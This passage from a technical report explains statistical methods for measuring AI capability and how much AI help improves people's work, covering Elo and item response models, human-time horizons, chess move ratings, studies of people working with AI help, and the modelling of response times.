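An AI that finishes 60% of its games and wins 70% of those wins 42% overall. Against opponents who all have the same rating, a 42% win rate puts the AI about 56 Elo points below them. In the games it finishes, it plays about 147 points above them. A developer who improves only its handling of the rules could raise its overall rating by up to 200 points without improving its strategy.

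The rating from finished games can be too high, because an AI that tends to make invalid moves in complicated positions will finish only the simpler games. The framework links the two parts through a small set of shared skills, and estimates both each model's skills and what each game requires. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) instead had 15 AI researchers rate how much each game demands of six abilities, and combined these ratings with Bradley–Terry scores. This gives the demands a meaning from the start, though it depends on the raters' judgement. Estimated skills fit the results better because they are fitted to them, but an analyst has to work out afterwards what they mean.

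A fair comparison with people also requires similar interfaces. Many chess sites prevent people from making illegal moves, while an AI that types its moves can make one at any time. A difference in how often people and AIs forfeit for illegal moves would then partly reflect the interface.

### Human time as the unit

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used the third procedure. They fitted a 2PL model to AIs' successes and failures on tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and office work, without any human answers. For 170 of the tasks, the research organisation METR had published how long people take. The researchers drew a straight line through these tasks:

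log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty b multiplied the time by about 2.26, so the time doubled about every 0.85 units. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so the same line converts an AI's ability into its *time horizon*, the time people take on tasks where the AI has an even chance of success. If a task of difficulty 0 takes people 10 minutes, an AI of ability 3 has a time horizon of 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes.

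By this measure, the best models released in 2025 had horizons of roughly 1.4 to 2.5 hours, and the horizon doubled about every six months. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months using human times directly. At an 80% chance of success, the 2025 models' horizons were mostly below one hour.

The line also predicts human times for new tasks from AIs' results alone. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and twice the recorded time, but they explained only 45% of the variation. The fit may be weaker than on METR's tasks partly because those range from single computer actions to research projects, and a line explains more of the variation over such a wide range. The check excluded challenges that no AI had solved, because the model cannot reliably estimate their difficulty.

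A task's predicted time is its difficulty for AIs, converted to human time at the average rate. If people solve a visual puzzle in two minutes, but AIs fail it as often as they fail hour-long programming tasks, the predicted time for the puzzle will be about an hour.

The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. These people knew the field but had no experience with the particular task. An engineer who maintains the software involved might need a fifth of the time, which would turn a two-hour horizon into 24 minutes. A beginner might need days, or might never finish and so have no completion time to record.

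If maintainers were five times as fast on every task, the horizon measured in their time would be a fifth as long but would still double every six months. But familiarity may well save proportionally more time on long tasks. If maintainers' times grew only as the 0.8 power of METR's times, the horizon measured in their time would double every seven and a half months. The reference group therefore affects both how capable AI appears and how fast it appears to improve.

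Cybench's recorded times come from another group, the first competitors to solve each challenge, who are usually much faster than a typical expert. Predictions in METR's units should be longer than these times, so the close agreement between the two is hard to interpret as proof that the conversion is right.

### Chess moves judged by an engine

Chess positions rarely repeat. Biswas notes in *Measuring Intrinsic Quality of Human Decisions* that even top players often leave known positions by about move 15. Too few people therefore face the same position for an analyst to estimate its difficulty from their moves. A chess engine, a program stronger than any human, can supply the missing information by evaluating every legal move.

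Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, use these values to rate players by their moves and ignore who won. Their model gives the chance pᵢ of choosing move i in terms of the chance p₀ of choosing the best move:

pᵢ = p₀^α, where α = e^((δ/s)^c)

The gap δ measures how much worse move i is than the best move, and it shrinks when one side is already far ahead. The two parameters describe the player. A low *sensitivity* s means, despite the name, that the player notices small differences in value, and a high *consistency* c means the player rarely makes very poor moves.

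Suppose a position has only two reasonable moves, worth 0.5 and 0.3 pawns to the player. The gap δ is ln(1.5/1.3), or 0.143. With s at 0.1 and c at 0.5, the player finds the better move about 70% of the time. Lowering s to 0.05 raises this to about 77%.

To rate a player, Regan and Biswas first fit s and c to that player's moves. They then calculate the average error that someone with these parameters would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. Because everyone gets the same set, a player gains nothing from having had quiet positions in which mistakes are rare. Finally, they convert the error to the Elo scale:

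rating = 3475 − 13,896 × average error

This line comes from tournament games between players rated about 2200 to 2700. An average error of 0.0561 gives a rating of 2695, and a player who always agreed with the engine, Rybka 3, would get 3475. The unit is therefore an Elo point among human tournament players, but the upper end of the scale is defined by agreement with that one engine at one search depth.

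The researchers tested the method on world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, which they had not used to fit the line. All 21,397 moves gave a rating of 2728, and the players' official ratings averaged 2730. Estimates from single matches were much less certain. Vladimir Kramnik's 274 moves in the 2008 match gave a rating of 2534, with an interval from 2246 to 2821, and his official rating was 2772 at the time.

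Move-based ratings can also compare champions of different generations, and an AI could receive one without playing any people. But its rating would be harder to interpret than a person's, because the line depends on human patterns of error. An AI that plays almost perfectly but occasionally gives away its queen could have the same average error as a steady club player. An AI stronger than Rybka 3 would also lose points whenever it found a better move than the engine.

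Biswas proposed going further by deriving each position's 2PL parameters from the engine. An engine searches one move deeper at a time, and each depth can stand in for a respondent of a certain ability. In one position from the 2008 championship, a knight capture looked good at every depth from 6 to 16 half-moves, but at depth 17 it turned out to lose the equivalent of more than two pawns. Such a position should separate players who look far ahead from those who do not, so it should have high discrimination.

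### Which humans define "human level"

The people behind these scales were crowd workers, quiz enthusiasts, technical experts and tournament chess players. None of these groups represents people in general. An invented AI of ability 1 shows how much the choice matters, assuming that ability is normally distributed in each group:

| Reference group | Mean ability | Standard deviation | AI's percentile |
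|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0 | 1 | 84 |
| Quiz enthusiasts | 1.5 | 0.8 | 27 |
| All adults | −1 | 1.5 | 91 |

The AI's position on the scale is the same in every row. Whether it is above "human level" depends on whom the analyst counts.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world population as the reference. They build on the rating scheme of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, which grades how much a question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. An item's level L would then follow from the share p of all people who could answer it:

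L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in 10 can answer an item of level 1, and one in 1,000 can answer an item of level 3. No test has a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers use language models to estimate this proportion, p. Each model receives the question, the success rate in a known group and a description of both populations, then adjusts for differences such as age, schooling and language.

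The researchers tested this adjustment by having the language models predict a whole sample's success rates from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On an open reasoning test called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The predictions also ordered the TIMSS questions less accurately than the unadjusted rates did, with a correlation with the true rates of about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83.

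Even the good result on ICAR came from extrapolating from part of a sample to the whole sample. Extrapolating from test-takers to all of humanity is a much larger step, and there are no true rates to check the estimates against. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance.

Their estimates show that the same level can be much rarer among people on one scale than on another. The base was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, which measures how much work a question involves. By the formula, about one person in 130 could answer a level 3 knowledge question, but only one in about 33,000 could answer a level 3 volume question. If an AI reached level 3 on both scales, far fewer people would match it on volume than on knowledge. For comprehension, the base was close to 1, which means that questions rated as more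 demanding were hardly any harder for people. A higher level on that scale is therefore almost no indication of how many people an AI outperforms.

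## Players who work with an AI's help

When an AI advises a player, its capability parameter is the boost it gives that player. Evaluators often call this boost *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

An AI's help can raise a player's performance without raising the player's own capability. In the Othello part of *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, players with an AI's help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, and players without it finished with 21.5. When both groups then played alone, the group that had been helped finished with only 0.25 discs more (95% interval −0.6 to 1.1). The boost therefore measures what people can do with the AI and isn't evidence of learning.

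### Two plans for one question

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. Half the questions were maths problems and half were trivia that required several facts. GPT-4o had failed all of the original questions without a plan. The researchers divided the questions among four models, and each model wrote two plans for each of its questions. They told the models not to reveal the answers.

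Most players first saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help more. The website then gave them one of the two at random, whatever they had picked, and revealed it one step at a time. Players had three minutes and could use a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia.

The researchers recorded 4,388 uses of the 600 plans, or about seven per plan. With so few uses, one plan could easily get stronger players than the other by chance. No player could try both plans, because the first attempt would give away the answer. The researchers therefore treated each combination of question and plan as an item and fitted a 2PL model:

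chance of a correct first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the player's skill, b is the difficulty of this question with this plan, and a is the item's discrimination. A second equation uses the same skill and difficulty to model the time taken on correct answers.

An item's difficulty b depends on both its question and its plan. If two items share a question, the difference in their difficulties comes only from the plans. If b is −1.0 with the first plan and −0.4 with the second, the first is 0.6 logits more helpful. If both items have a discrimination of 1, a player of skill 0 succeeds 73% of the time with the first plan and 60% with the second. When the discriminations differ, which plan is better can depend on the player's skill.

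These gaps compare plans, not the AIs that wrote them, because no question has plans from two different models. To find out which AI writes the most helpful plans, a developer could have every AI write a plan for every question and give each AI one parameter shared by all its plans, like the generator effect for images.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Balepur and colleagues used the estimated difficulties to label the more helpful plan in each pair. They then checked how often other signals picked the same plan:

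| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Players' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgement | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own results when it followed the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models, trained mostly on people's preferences | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, give or take about 4 points with 150 questions of each kind, so players' preferences were barely better than guessing. For a trivia question about the film-maker Andrew Stanton's notable works, players preferred a plan to find his biggest box office hit. Only 67% succeeded with it, because several of them landed on an irrelevant page when they searched. Everyone succeeded with the other plan, which was to find his major films.

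Some of the low scores come from noise in the labels. If players succeed 70% of the time and each plan is used seven times, the estimated gap between two plans has a standard error of about 1.2 logits. If the true gaps had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, even someone who always knew the better plan would match the labels only about 63% of the time. The response times add information, so the highest achievable match rate is probably above 63%.

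Players were about as fast and accurate when the website happened to give them the plan they had preferred as when it gave them the other one, a result that does not depend on these labels. Players in this game could not tell in advance which plan would help them. An AI that wins the most votes on a site like Arena may therefore not be the one that helps people most.

### A parameter for each helper

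In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann estimated how much two AIs, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, helped people answer questions. They used data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 questions. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine others while chatting with one of the AIs, chosen at random. Some had to answer each of the nine alone before they could ask the AI. Workers earned ten cents for each correct answer, and the website blocked them from copying and pasting the question into the chat.

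In the report's notation, with A for the AI's parameter and d for the change in a question's difficulty, their model is:

log-odds alone = θ − b

log-odds with the AI = (κ + A) − (b + d)

The *collaborative ability* κ is a person's skill at working with an AI. The parameter A is the AI's capability, with one value for GPT-4o and another for Llama. The question has difficulty b for people working alone, and d is the change in that difficulty when they have an AI.

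For example, a person with θ = 0 and κ = 0.3 answers a question with b = 0.5 and d = −0.2. Working alone, the person has log-odds of −0.5, or a 38% chance of answering correctly. With an AI whose A is 1.2, the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, or a 77% chance. With an AI whose A is 0.9, the chance is 71%.

Each person used only one AI, so the comparison between the AIs relies on random assignment to make the two groups about equally good at working with an AI.

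GPT-4o was probably a better helper than Llama, though Riedl and Weidmann see no clear advantage for either AI. On average, GPT-4o raised people's chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The 95% intervals for these estimates overlap, but that can happen even when the difference is reliable. The researchers also used the model to simulate how often people would switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The net gain was 20 points with GPT-4o (interval 17.4 to 23) and 12.7 points with Llama (interval 9.8 to 15.5), and these intervals do not overlap.

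### Why the gap between the AIs shrank

On their own, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 39%. With a person, this 32-point gap shrank to about six points, or from about 1.3 to about 0.3 on the log-odds scale.

The solo scores come from a test in which the AIs had to reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues also tested them without that restriction, so they could write out their reasoning as they did in the chats. Weighting the results for each subject by its number of questions gives these averages:

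| Who answers | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, single letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free to explain | 87% | 64% |
| Person who asks the AI straight away | 78% | 69% |
| Person who first answers alone | 78% | 73% |

People working alone got 55.5% right. The gap between the AIs is smaller when they can explain than in the single-letter test, and it shrinks considerably further when people work with them. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone in the single-letter test, as Riedl and Weidmann report, but worse than GPT-4o alone when it could explain. People with Llama did better than Llama alone in both tests.

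Chang and colleagues found that people corrected Llama's mistakes more often than GPT-4o's. More than 300 conversations with GPT-4o ended with a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. Usually the person had left out part of the question, such as a number needed for the calculation.

A solo test can therefore rank two AIs differently from a test with people. Suppose one AI solves 90% of complete questions but only 60% of the shortened versions that people type, while another solves 80% and 70%. The first scores higher on the solo test, but the second helps people more if they rely on its answers. The boost from an AI's help also depends on the interface. If people could have pasted in the questions, GPT-4o would probably have lost less of its lead.

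### Evidence against mere copying

People could gain from an AI simply by copying its answers. In a pilot of the ChatBench study, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of the new answers matched the AI's. Riedl and Weidmann use several tests to argue that copying cannot explain the whole boost.

The researchers first looked at questions that the AI usually failed alone. People gained 0.80 logits on these, compared with 1.40 on questions the AI could solve. But people may have copied a correct answer from the chat on many of the "unsolvable" questions, because the researchers sorted the questions by the single-letter test. Llama got 43% of the elementary maths questions right in that test and 88% when it could explain. The 0.80-logit gain therefore doesn't show that people benefited from anything other than copying.

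They also looked at 1,395 cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, or the reverse. They added the share of correct first answers that people kept to the share of correct AI answers that people adopted. Someone who keeps 60% of their answers regardless of who is right would keep 60% of their correct answers and adopt 40% of the AI's, for a total of 1. The actual total was 1.47, which suggests that people could often tell who was right.

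This test also relies on the single-letter results. If the AI's chat answers are right on 60% of the questions it failed in the single-letter test and 90% of those it passed, a player who always copies the chat answers has a total of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5.

A more convincing test uses the AIs' results when they were free to explain. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, people with an AI did 4.6 percentage points better than the more accurate of the two, with an interval from 0.9 to 8.1. Even this gain could include copying, because a person's follow-up questions may lead the AI to a correct answer that it would not have reached alone, though the person would still have contributed to that answer.

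Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded what the AIs told the players. In their trivia tournament, 23 experienced players in nine teams competed alongside 16 AI agents. On bonus questions, a team first gave its own answer, then saw two AIs' answers with explanations, and then gave a final answer. In 5.5% of cases, the final answer was right although neither the team nor the AIs had been right at first. Some of these teams might have corrected themselves without the AIs by thinking again.

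The tournament's rules would also distort a simple ranking of the AIs by their teams' results. The lowest-scoring teams chose their AI teammates first, so the AIs with the best reputations tended to join weaker teams. These AIs would look less helpful than they were unless the analyst adjusted for team skill.

### One-way advice

Riedl and Weidmann compared these conversations with an older experiment in which people received advice but could not discuss it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

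The reanalysis used 65,840 answers from 1,621 people, whom the original researchers had randomly assigned to work alone or with the AI's advice:

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with advice | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
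| Change when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

People with advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, but only because the AI was right often enough. On each of the 23 items that the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. The AI got 65% of the logic questions right. With its advice, people gained an average of 24.7 points on those questions and lost an average of 14.2 points on the rest, for an overall gain of about 11 points. If people followed the advice just as readily, this gain would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 37%.

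The researchers also asked whether the results would hold for other questions of the same kind. For the reviews, people with advice would probably still do better than both people alone and the AI alone. For the logic questions, the estimated lead was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so the lead could be due to the particular 20 questions chosen.

Riedl and Weidmann see this as a control for their main study. The same approach found a loss wherever the one-way advice was wrong, so it does not find gains automatically. But "wrong" means different things in the two datasets. People in the advice experiment saw a wrong answer, while in the conversations the AI had failed a single-letter test and may still have given the right answer in the chat. Part of the contrast may therefore come from how the researchers classified the questions. Repeating the comparison with the answers the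 AI gave in each chat would settle this.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Solo and collaborative ability are related but distinct. Their correlation was 0.34 in the main analysis and 0.64 among the people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was measured more precisely. Even with a correlation of 0.64, people can rank differently when they work with an AI than when they work alone.

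People with one more logit of solo ability performed only about 0.46 logits better when they had an AI. A person 1 logit below average therefore gained about 1.1 logits more from the AI than a person 1 logit above average. If a company tested one AI with beginners and an identical one with experts, the AI tested with beginners would appear to give a much larger boost.

Riedl and Weidmann also studied what makes people good at working with an AI. They used a language model to score people's messages for signs of *theory of mind*, which here means thinking about what the AI knows and needs to be told. People with higher scores gained more from the AI, but the evidence that they also did better alone was weak. Since the scores come from the messages, a well-written message could earn a high score and get a better reply even if its writer hadn't thought about what the AI knew.

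### Older AIs and newer ones

The parameter A measures how much an AI helped these online workers answer multiple-choice questions through this chat window. Different users, tasks or interfaces could change both A and the ranking of the AIs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024 and are far behind current models, so the 24 and 16 points are not reliable estimates for AIs in use now.

The finding that AI help improves people's results has much broader support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with an AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The results varied widely between studies, and the researchers checked only small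 samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, the pattern resembles the one for GPT-4o when it was free to explain, where people did better with its help than without it, but not as well as GPT-4o did alone.

On the ChatBench questions, people who get 55.5% right alone can gain at most 44.5 percentage points, however strong the AI. Two AIs that solve nearly every question would tie in a solo test, but they could still help people by different amounts if one copes better with incomplete questions or explains its answers more convincingly. In Riedl and Weidmann's simulations, GPT-4o's help turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of cases, and in about two thirds of those its advice was correct. More accurate advice would not prevent the losses that follow correct advice, so they could account for more of the difference between AI helpers as AIs improve.

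## Response time: what it reveals and when to adjust for it

An AI can change how quickly players answer as well as how often they are right. Players answer faster when the AI gives them a helpful plan and slower when it makes a well-hidden error. Most games record response times automatically, so an analyst can easily add them to the model, but whether to include them depends on what caused the differences in time.

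A game's designer sets the *time limit*, such as the 120 seconds per photograph in Yadav and colleagues' game. The limit can affect the result, but nothing that happens during play changes the limit. If version 1 of an AI had a two-minute limit and version 2 had a one-minute limit, the limit would be a confounder, and the analyst should adjust for it.

Players choose how long to take within the time limit. This *chosen time* depends on the player's pace, the item and the AI. Like success or failure, it is an outcome of the attempt, so adjusting for it can remove part of the AI's effect.

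Someone who answers a long question after one second cannot have read it. Such a short time is a sign of low effort, and the answer contains almost no information about the player's skill or the AI.

### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

People usually make more mistakes when they have to hurry. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, stresses that this trade-off holds within one person and need not hold between people. An invented example shows the difference:

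| Player | Success after 10 seconds | Success after 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 65% |
| Expert | 75% | 88% |

Both players do better with more time. But suppose the novice always takes 40 seconds and the expert always takes 10. The data then contain only the novice's 65% and the expert's 75%, so the slower player is less accurate. An analyst who plotted accuracy against time across many such players might conclude that thinking longer lowers accuracy. To see the trade-off between speed and accuracy, researchers have to make the same players speed up or slow down.

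The example also shows that an ability estimate partly reflects the pace a player chooses. The expert is 1.1 to 1.4 logits better than the novice when both play at the same pace, but only 0.5 logits better at the paces they chose.

If something other than the AI changes how fast players choose to answer, it can distort a comparison of two AIs. For instance, a company might run a weekend event with a bonus for fast answers just after introducing version 2. Players would rush and miss more of the AI's errors, making version 2 look better than it is.

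### A joint model of accuracy and time

The standard way to analyse both outcomes comes from van der Linden (2007), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. Success and time each get their own equation. Success follows an ordinary item response model, with the player's ability and the item's difficulty. For time, the equation is:

log time = time intensity − speed + noise

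The *time intensity* is the amount of work the item requires, and the *speed* is the player's pace. The model uses the logarithm of response time because many response times are short and a few are very long. If an item has a time intensity of 3.4, a player with speed 0 typically takes e^3.4, or about 30 seconds. A player with speed 0.5 takes about 18 seconds, and one with speed −0.5 takes about 49.

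Items need a time intensity because response time depends on how much work an item takes as well as how fast the person works. Van der Linden compares a sum of two three-digit numbers with a longer sum that also includes two two-digit numbers. Someone who takes 13 seconds on the longer sum may be working faster than someone who takes 9 seconds on the shorter one. The longer sum is hardly more difficult, since anyone who can add the large numbers can add the small ones. The model therefore treats time intensity and difficulty separately.

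A second layer of the model links the two equations. It lets ability correlate with speed across players, and difficulty correlate with time intensity across items. The analyst estimates both correlations from the data instead of assuming them. Van der Linden collected these results:

| Test | Ability and speed | Difficulty and time intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US military entrance test | 0.04 | 0.65 |
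| US accounting exam | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quantitative part of a management school admission test | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Harder items usually took longer. More able people were sometimes faster and sometimes slower, and on a science test for college students the correlation between ability and speed was as low as −0.65. Van der Linden suggests that able people manage their time better, so they hurry when the time limit is tight and slow down when it is generous. Low effort may also contribute to the negative correlation, because students who click through a test answer quickly and score poorly.

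The correlation between speed and ability limits how much response times can improve an ability estimate. At a correlation of 0.30, even perfect knowledge of a player's speed would reduce the uncertainty about their ability by only 5%. At −0.65, it would reduce it by 24%. Many game sessions contain only a handful of answers, so even a small reduction helps, but response times are unlikely to make up for missing answers.

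Raw times can mislead even when ability and speed are unrelated. In the military test, more able people spent substantially more time in total, although the correlation between ability and speed in the table is close to zero. The test was adaptive, so it gave more able people harder items, which took longer (van der Linden, 2005, an earlier report version of *A Hierarchical Framework*). Games that raise the difficulty for successful players will produce the same pattern.

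The model assumes that each player keeps a constant speed. It also assumes that once ability and speed are known, the time spent on an item gives no further information about whether the answer was right. The second assumption nearly held in the accounting exam, where the average violation was about half a second on items that took about a minute. The model may fit less well for a game that people play on their phones between other activities. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes an extension in which a person's speed can change during the test.

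To compare versions of an AI, an analyst can add one parameter per version to each equation:

log-odds of success = θ − b − s

log time = time intensity + w − speed + noise

Here s is the capability parameter from the error-hunting games, and w is the delay the version causes. Both are 0 for version 1. If w is 0.5 for version 2, the same player takes about 65% longer on the same item than with version 1. Neither equation contains the other's outcome, so s includes the AI's whole effect on success, even any part that results from a change in response time.

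### One skill for both outcomes

On the Planorama website, where people answered questions with the help of AI-written plans, Balepur and colleagues used a simpler version. Each player has a single skill θ, which appears in both equations. In simplified notation, the time equation is:

log time = base + g × (b − θ) + noise

Here g is how strongly response time on the item depends on skill, and b is the item's difficulty, rescaled for this equation. If the base is 3.5, g is 0.4 and b is 0.5, a player of skill 0 takes about 40 seconds and a player of skill 1 takes about 27.

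This equation treats a slow player as a less skilled one. A careful person who answers everything correctly in 90 seconds gets a lower skill estimate than someone who does so in 30. In van der Linden's terms, the model assumes that ability and speed are perfectly correlated, whereas the highest correlation in his collection is 0.30.

Combining accuracy and speed into a single difficulty per plan is defensible for this study. Balepur and colleagues defined a helpful plan as one that leads to the right answer quickly, and they paid bonuses to the most accurate and fastest players. But a single difficulty does not distinguish a plan that made players more accurate from one that only made them quicker, so an analyst who wants to know that needs separate parameters for accuracy and speed.

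The researchers also modelled time only for correct answers, reasoning that the speed of a failure is weak evidence of how helpful a plan is. This can make a bad plan look fast. Suppose strong players take 30 seconds and weak players 90, whichever plan they get. Strong players succeed 90% of the time with either plan, while weak players succeed 80% of the time with the good plan and 20% with the bad one. With equal numbers of strong and weak players, correct answers take an average of 58 seconds with the good plan and 41 with the bad one. The bad plan seems quicker only because most of the slow players failed with it, so their times were left out.

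Including skill in the time equation corrects for this to the extent that the skill estimates are accurate. Planorama's players used about 35 plans each on average, far more than most games collect. The 180-second limit causes a similar problem, because no correct-answer time is recorded for players who would have needed four minutes. An analyst can account for this by recording these cases as "more than 180 seconds" instead of leaving them out.

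### Why time does not belong in the success equation

Many analysts control for response time by adding the observed time to the equation for success. This can remove part of the effect they want to measure.

Suppose that one extra unit of ability raises a player's log-odds of success by 1 in total. It also shortens log time by 0.5, so the player needs about 39% less time. The analyst adds log time to the success equation, and it receives a weight of −0.4, meaning that slower answers are more often wrong. The equation now credits part of the benefit of ability to time:

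(−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.2

The remaining effect of ability is 0.8. The players are as good as before, but a fifth of their advantage is now counted under another variable.

The same happens to the estimate of the AI's effect. If version 2's errors are harder to find, players will miss more of them and spend longer looking. Suppose version 2 lowers the log-odds of finding an error by 1 in total and increases log time by 0.5. With the same weight of −0.4 on log time, the equation attributes 0.2 of the difference to slow players and only 0.8 to the AI. Comparing players at equal times therefore leaves out some of the difficulty of finding version 2's errors.

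Players spend longer on errors they are failing to see, so a long response time is mostly a sign of difficulty. A negative weight on time therefore rarely means that looking longer makes people worse at finding errors.

If extra time does help, the adjustment goes wrong in the opposite direction, because players who face version 2 partly make up for its subtler errors by searching longer. With a weight of +0.4, the adjusted s would be 1.2, which describes how much harder version 2's errors would be if players could not take the extra time. That may be worth knowing, but a fixed time limit would measure it more reliably.

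Adjusting for time can distort a comparison even if time has no influence on success. Version 2 slows everyone down, so players who took 30 seconds against it are, on average, faster people than those who took 30 seconds against version 1. If faster people also tend to be more able, the adjustment matches stronger players facing version 2 with weaker players facing version 1. If ability and speed have a correlation of 0.3, and differences in pace and random noise contribute equally to the spread of times, the adjusted comparison would understate version 2's advantage by about 0.15 logits. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the adjustment itself unbalances the groups. The problem shrinks as the model gets more answers per player and can estimate ability directly.

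An analyst may still have good reason to correct for pace, as in the weekend bonus example. It is safer to do this with the player's speed estimated from items that are the same for everyone, such as the anchor errors described earlier, because the AI under test doesn't affect how quickly the player handles those.

### The time term in the photograph game

The equation that Yadav and colleagues proposed for their photograph game includes the observed time t directly. Its time term, τ(1 − t/T), shrinks as the player uses more of the time limit T. Because the weight τ must be positive, the equation always gives quick questions a higher chance of exposing an error.

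The developers' time-pressure term varies with how long players chose to take, not with the pressure from the time limit, which was the same for everyone. A quick question, like any fast answer, can come from insight or carelessness.

Fixing the sign in advance also means that the assumption cannot be corrected from the data. If questions that players thought about for longer were in fact better, the fitted τ could only come out near zero. The benefit of thinking would then raise the ability scores of players who took their time, and the results would not show that this had happened.

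Van der Linden's review includes a model by the Dutch psychologist Edward Roskam that fixes the opposite sign:

log-odds of success = θ + log time − b

In Roskam's model, doubling the time spent on an item always adds 0.69 to the log-odds of solving it, so even a novice would eventually solve any item. It predicts a better result for a slow player, while the photograph game's equation predicts a worse one. In both equations, the direction of the effect comes from assumptions about how people work.

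The time term also affects how much of an improvement in the AI shows up as difficulty. Suppose the developers introduced a better version, and the average time players needed to think of a promising question rose from 50 seconds to 80. With τ at 1, the time term would fall by 30/120, or 0.25 logits. If players' log-odds of success fell by 0.8 in total, only the remaining 0.55 would be counted as difficulty.

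The planned use of the model has a similar weakness. The developers wanted to keep only questions whose predicted chance of exposing an error was above a threshold. In the worked example from the section on error-hunting, the model predicted an 84% chance for a question asked after 30 seconds and a 73% chance for one asked after 110 seconds. An 80% threshold would discard the slower question, even if the player had used those 110 seconds to find a half-hidden clock.

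### What players' own timing predicts

Data from real tests don't support assuming that extra response time always raises or always lowers accuracy. *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) examined 29 data sets from cognitive tasks in which people mostly chose their own pace. When a person took a little longer than usual, their accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes did not. The direction may depend on how hard the item is for that person. Response time was usually a weak predictor of whether an answer was right.

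These results do not contradict the trade-off, because nobody told the people in these data sets to hurry. Extra thought can help someone answer an item, but people also spend longer on items they find hard, and the two effects can cancel out. Domingue and colleagues also found that people whose speed varied more from item to item tended to have lower ability, so irregular timing may be a more useful clue to ability than slow timing.

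Chess offers a much larger record. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. This avoids relying on a chess engine's evaluation of each move. Their data contained 24.6 million such decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top tournament players. To analyze response time, they used the server's games in which each player had three minutes in total.

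The researchers compared the player's rating, the time available, and the difficulty of the position as predictors of blunders. Difficulty was by far the most useful. Even simple counts helped, such as the number of legal moves and how many of them were blunders. When only one move preserved the result, players blundered more often as the number of alternatives increased.

This is a reason for an analyst with a limited budget to estimate each item's difficulty accurately before refining the treatment of time. Time may still matter more than this result suggests, because a predictor looks weak when it varies little, and all of these games had the same three-minute limit. Longer games might give a different ranking.

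An analyst comparing chess positions can adjust for the time left on the player's clock. Unlike the time spent on a move, it is fixed before the player sees the new position, so the difficulty of that position cannot have influenced it. If the opponent is an AI, however, the time left also reflects how much trouble the AI's earlier moves caused. Adjusting for it would then hide part of the AI's strength, just as adjusting for search time does in an error-hunting game.

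### Varying the time limit at random

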